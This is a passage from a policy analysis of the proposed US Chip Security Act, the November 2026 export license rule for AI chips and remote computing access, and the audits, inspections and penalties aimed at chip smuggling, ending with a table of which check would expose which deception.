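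The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version on 26 March 2026, three weeks before the hearing. The vote was 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. This version requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, and location verification is only one of the options.

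Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a closely related text for the annual defense bill in June. It lists four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, one of its subsidiaries or another organization the department trusts, confirming that it can account for all the chips;
- ping-based location verification;
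- any other method that the department finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The second option suits an American cloud company that runs its own data center abroad, because the company making the statement must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Supermicro could not have made such a statement about the servers it sold to Company-1 because it gave up control of them on delivery, so the department would have needed another mechanism for that sale.

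The department could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers. It might accept a signed statement for an American company's data center in Ireland but require location checks for a new customer in Thailand.

The June text also lets the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who has it. Such a record could have settled some questions about Megaspeed. McGuire argues that investigators now need to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers, which would be much easier with a central list.

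The deadlines are long:

| Step | Deadline in the June text | If the bill became law at the end of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exports | One year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
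| Stronger mechanisms, if the department wants them | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to this schedule because the main requirement in the committee's version takes effect after a year instead of the original 180 days, and stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Her reading of the dates is correct, but they are upper limits, so the department could move faster. At the pace of the spring 2025 shipments, a year is still enough time to move a very large number of servers.

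The June amendment is weaker than the committee's version in two ways. The committee wanted mechanisms that could detect diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", while the amendment ties the requirement to what the department recommends in its report to Congress. The committee's version also required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. The amendment lets the department leave out that requirement. Without mandatory reports, a seller could learn that thousands of servers had stopped responding and not tell BIS, which is a problem if some of its own managers are helping the buyer.

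The bill would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, about the price of 40 AI servers. The office also expects the bill to lead to penalties for very few additional people and companies. The estimate does not assess how much smuggling the bill would prevent. Ten employees could not inspect many sites themselves, so companies would do most of the work.

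By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was as part of the defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico. The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the package. Two days later, McGuire wrote that Congress would probably pass three measures by the end of the year to strengthen export controls. A version of the act that lets the department settle for ordinary audits would add little to the checks that Company-1 allegedly passed.

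### Objections to the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia took a different view in private. He said that when he discussed the technical details with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

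Foster's account is secondhand and he wants the bill to pass, but it is consistent with what Nvidia already sells. The H100 and later chips can sign a random number, and timing a reply over the internet is routine. Calling the basic method "infeasible" therefore seems too strong. It is better described as untested, because a method that works in a demonstration can still produce many false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips behind different companies' firewalls. The association's objection also applies less to the current version of the bill than to the original, since the department can now choose site audits, which companies have carried out for years.

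*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that adversaries can easily fool the asset-reported and topology-based methods, and that delay-based methods are complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location. The criticism of the first two seems right and is a good reason to prefer delay-based methods. But precision matters less than the center suggests, because export controls depend mostly on which country a chip is in. An estimate accurate to within several hundred kilometers is enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, though it may not be enough near China's borders.

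The center also fears that new security features would give hackers new ways into the chips. This risk is real because any software that accepts outside messages can contain a flaw, but it is smaller if the software can only sign a number and cannot access the customer's work. The June text directs the department to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when it considers stronger mechanisms.

China's government has treated location tracking as a possible backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get into or control a chip. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its slogan against such requirements was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely.

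The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, overstates the bill's effect when it replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids these features. Under the wording the group quotes, nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This limits what the bill obliges the department to do, but does not bar a company from building a kill switch or Congress from requiring one later.

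Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that comes closer to what Nvidia and China fear. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect until the license was verified. This would counter smuggling by making a diverted chip less useful to its buyer. But a mistake or a political decision in Washington could also stop lawful customers' machines, and that risk could push some of them toward Chinese chips.

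To address that last problem, the current bill would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and other export powers had not dealt with foreign rivals. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

Rehman's other complaint bears most directly on Company-1. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, but she argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be, because a company could otherwise remove incriminating objects before the auditors arrived. In the Supermicro case, the group allegedly brought in replicas to prepare for two expected visits in four months, so it could easily have prepared for audits on a regular schedule.

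The word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, and the department could require them in its regulations. Supporters also have a good reason to keep audits on the list because, as the CAIS Action Fund points out, they are an option for data centers with no internet connection. But a careless audit would do the most harm at those sites, because the auditor would have no location data to compare with what the buyer presents.

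### Licenses for five more countries

The November 2026 rule addresses the problem earlier by requiring a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, as well as to the countries on the older restricted lists. BIS announced the rule under the title "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", and it took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS said it added the five countries because of the risk of diversion. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

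Buyers headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt, though the exporter has to report those sales. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data center in Malaysia without a license.

If Company-1 was the Bangkok firm OBON, Supermicro would need a license to sell to it today, as would a seller supplying Megaspeed in Singapore. Officials could compare OBON's data center with its orders before any servers shipped, and nobody at Supermicro could waive that review.

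A government license also binds every seller, which matters because a buyer refused by one company may be able to go to another. After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving AI chips from other Nvidia customers.

A license review is vulnerable because it relies largely on documents, and the smugglers allegedly produced many false ones. Officials have intelligence and export data that a seller lacks, but a well-prepared front company may still pass. BIS will also have many more applications to read.

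The rule does not cover sales inside the United States. EarthMade, the California reseller, and the straw buyers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly obtained their chips there. McGuire points out that US export controls also do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese companies located in the United States. His example is Aivres, which had been a main supplier to Megaspeed and is the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Neither a new license requirement for Singapore nor a location check at the first American warehouse would necessarily have flagged those purchases when they were made.

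#### Rented computing power

The other half of the rule concerns Chinese companies that use chips abroad without taking delivery. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Under the new rule, a company needs a license to supply chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s (95 servers) or about 330 B200s (42 servers).

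Linked data centers count together under the rule, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one large service among several connected buildings. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which aims to make controls on remote access consistent with those on physical shipments. Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

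A cloud company could once explain enormous orders by saying it had large Chinese clients. Now a seller who learns of such clients can infer that the order probably needs a license. But the rule depends on what the seller knows, and a buyer willing to lie about where its servers are can also lie about who rents them. Location verification would not help, because the chips would be where the buyer said they were. An investigator would need customer contracts, payment records or network traffic data to find out who was renting the servers.

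Licensed sales to China already carry a similar duty. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the Chinese recipient to screen its customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. American officials would find it hard to verify compliance inside China.

### Better visits and larger penalties

Someone will still have to visit the servers that do not reply. A surprise visit in December would have left Sun and Broker-1 no time to change the labels, but the replicas had allegedly been available since August. An officer who arrived unannounced and read only the stickers might have noticed some wrong numbers and accepted an excuse about a clerical error.

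The November rule could make short-notice visits easier to arrange. BIS can attach conditions to a license, so it could require a buyer in Thailand to agree to admit officials on a day or two's notice. The Thai government would still have to tolerate the visits.

Powering on a few randomly chosen machines would do more against replicas than making visits unannounced. BIS would need to add little more than written instructions, some training and the manufacturer's list of the chips in each server. There seems to be no good argument against making the test standard for large orders of AI servers.

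More officers would allow earlier and more frequent visits, and BIS has asked Congress to pay for 65 officers overseas. When the goods are replicas, though, how officers inspect them matters more than how many officers there are, because anyone who checks only labels will be fooled. Still, even an ordinary BIS visit to Company-1 in the autumn of 2024, when the compliance team first became concerned, might have come before the smugglers had any replicas to show.

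At the April hearing, Alperovitch proposed making greater use of civil penalties. Criminal cases are slow and require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case the government needs less evidence, and it can fine a company, take away its right to export, exclude it from government contracts and publicly name it as a violator. US law already allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so BIS could do much of this without new legislation.

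Penalties could make sellers check more carefully for smuggling, though they don't detect it themselves. Supermicro stood to gain about $2.5 billion in sales from Company-1 and is not a defendant in the criminal case. A realistic chance of a very large fine would give a company a financial reason to hire an independent auditor and take its compliance team's doubts more seriously.

Fines could punish companies that smugglers have deceived. A seller that expects to pay for every fraud may also stop selling to small foreign buyers, including honest ones. BIS could limit both problems by reducing the fine for a company that tested the machines, reported missing ones promptly and stopped shipping while it investigated. This would also reward sellers for making reports that the June version of the Chip Security Act may not require.

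### Which check would expose which deception

The last column of the table covers cases in which an employee or auditor is helping the smugglers. The other columns cover cases in which the person or company responsible carries out each check honestly.

| Check | Front company with false papers | Plain boxes or a false product name | Dummy servers with moved labels | An insider who helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
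| Location verification with a deadline for replies | Yes, if the servers leave for China | Only after the shipment | Yes, replicas cannot reply | Harder to hide if BIS also gets the results |
| Nvidia's optional software | Only if the buyer runs it | No | Only if the seller requires it | No |
| Periodic audit that reads labels | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Statement by an American operator | Does not suit sales to outside buyers | No | No | No |
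| License review under the November rule | Sometimes, before shipment | No | No | Partly, since officials review the sale too |
| Limits on remote access | Only if the supplier learns who the clients are | No | No | No |
| Visit without warning | Often, if the site is empty or unsuitable | No | Sometimes | Partly, if the insider gets no notice |
| Power-on test of randomly chosen machines | Only if servers are missing or fake | Yes, if officers test the cargo | Yes | Only if someone independent does the test |
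| More export control officers | More chances to catch it | No | Only if they test the machines | Yes, if they visit independently |
| Larger civil penalties | Indirectly, through more careful sellers | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly, through tighter internal controls |
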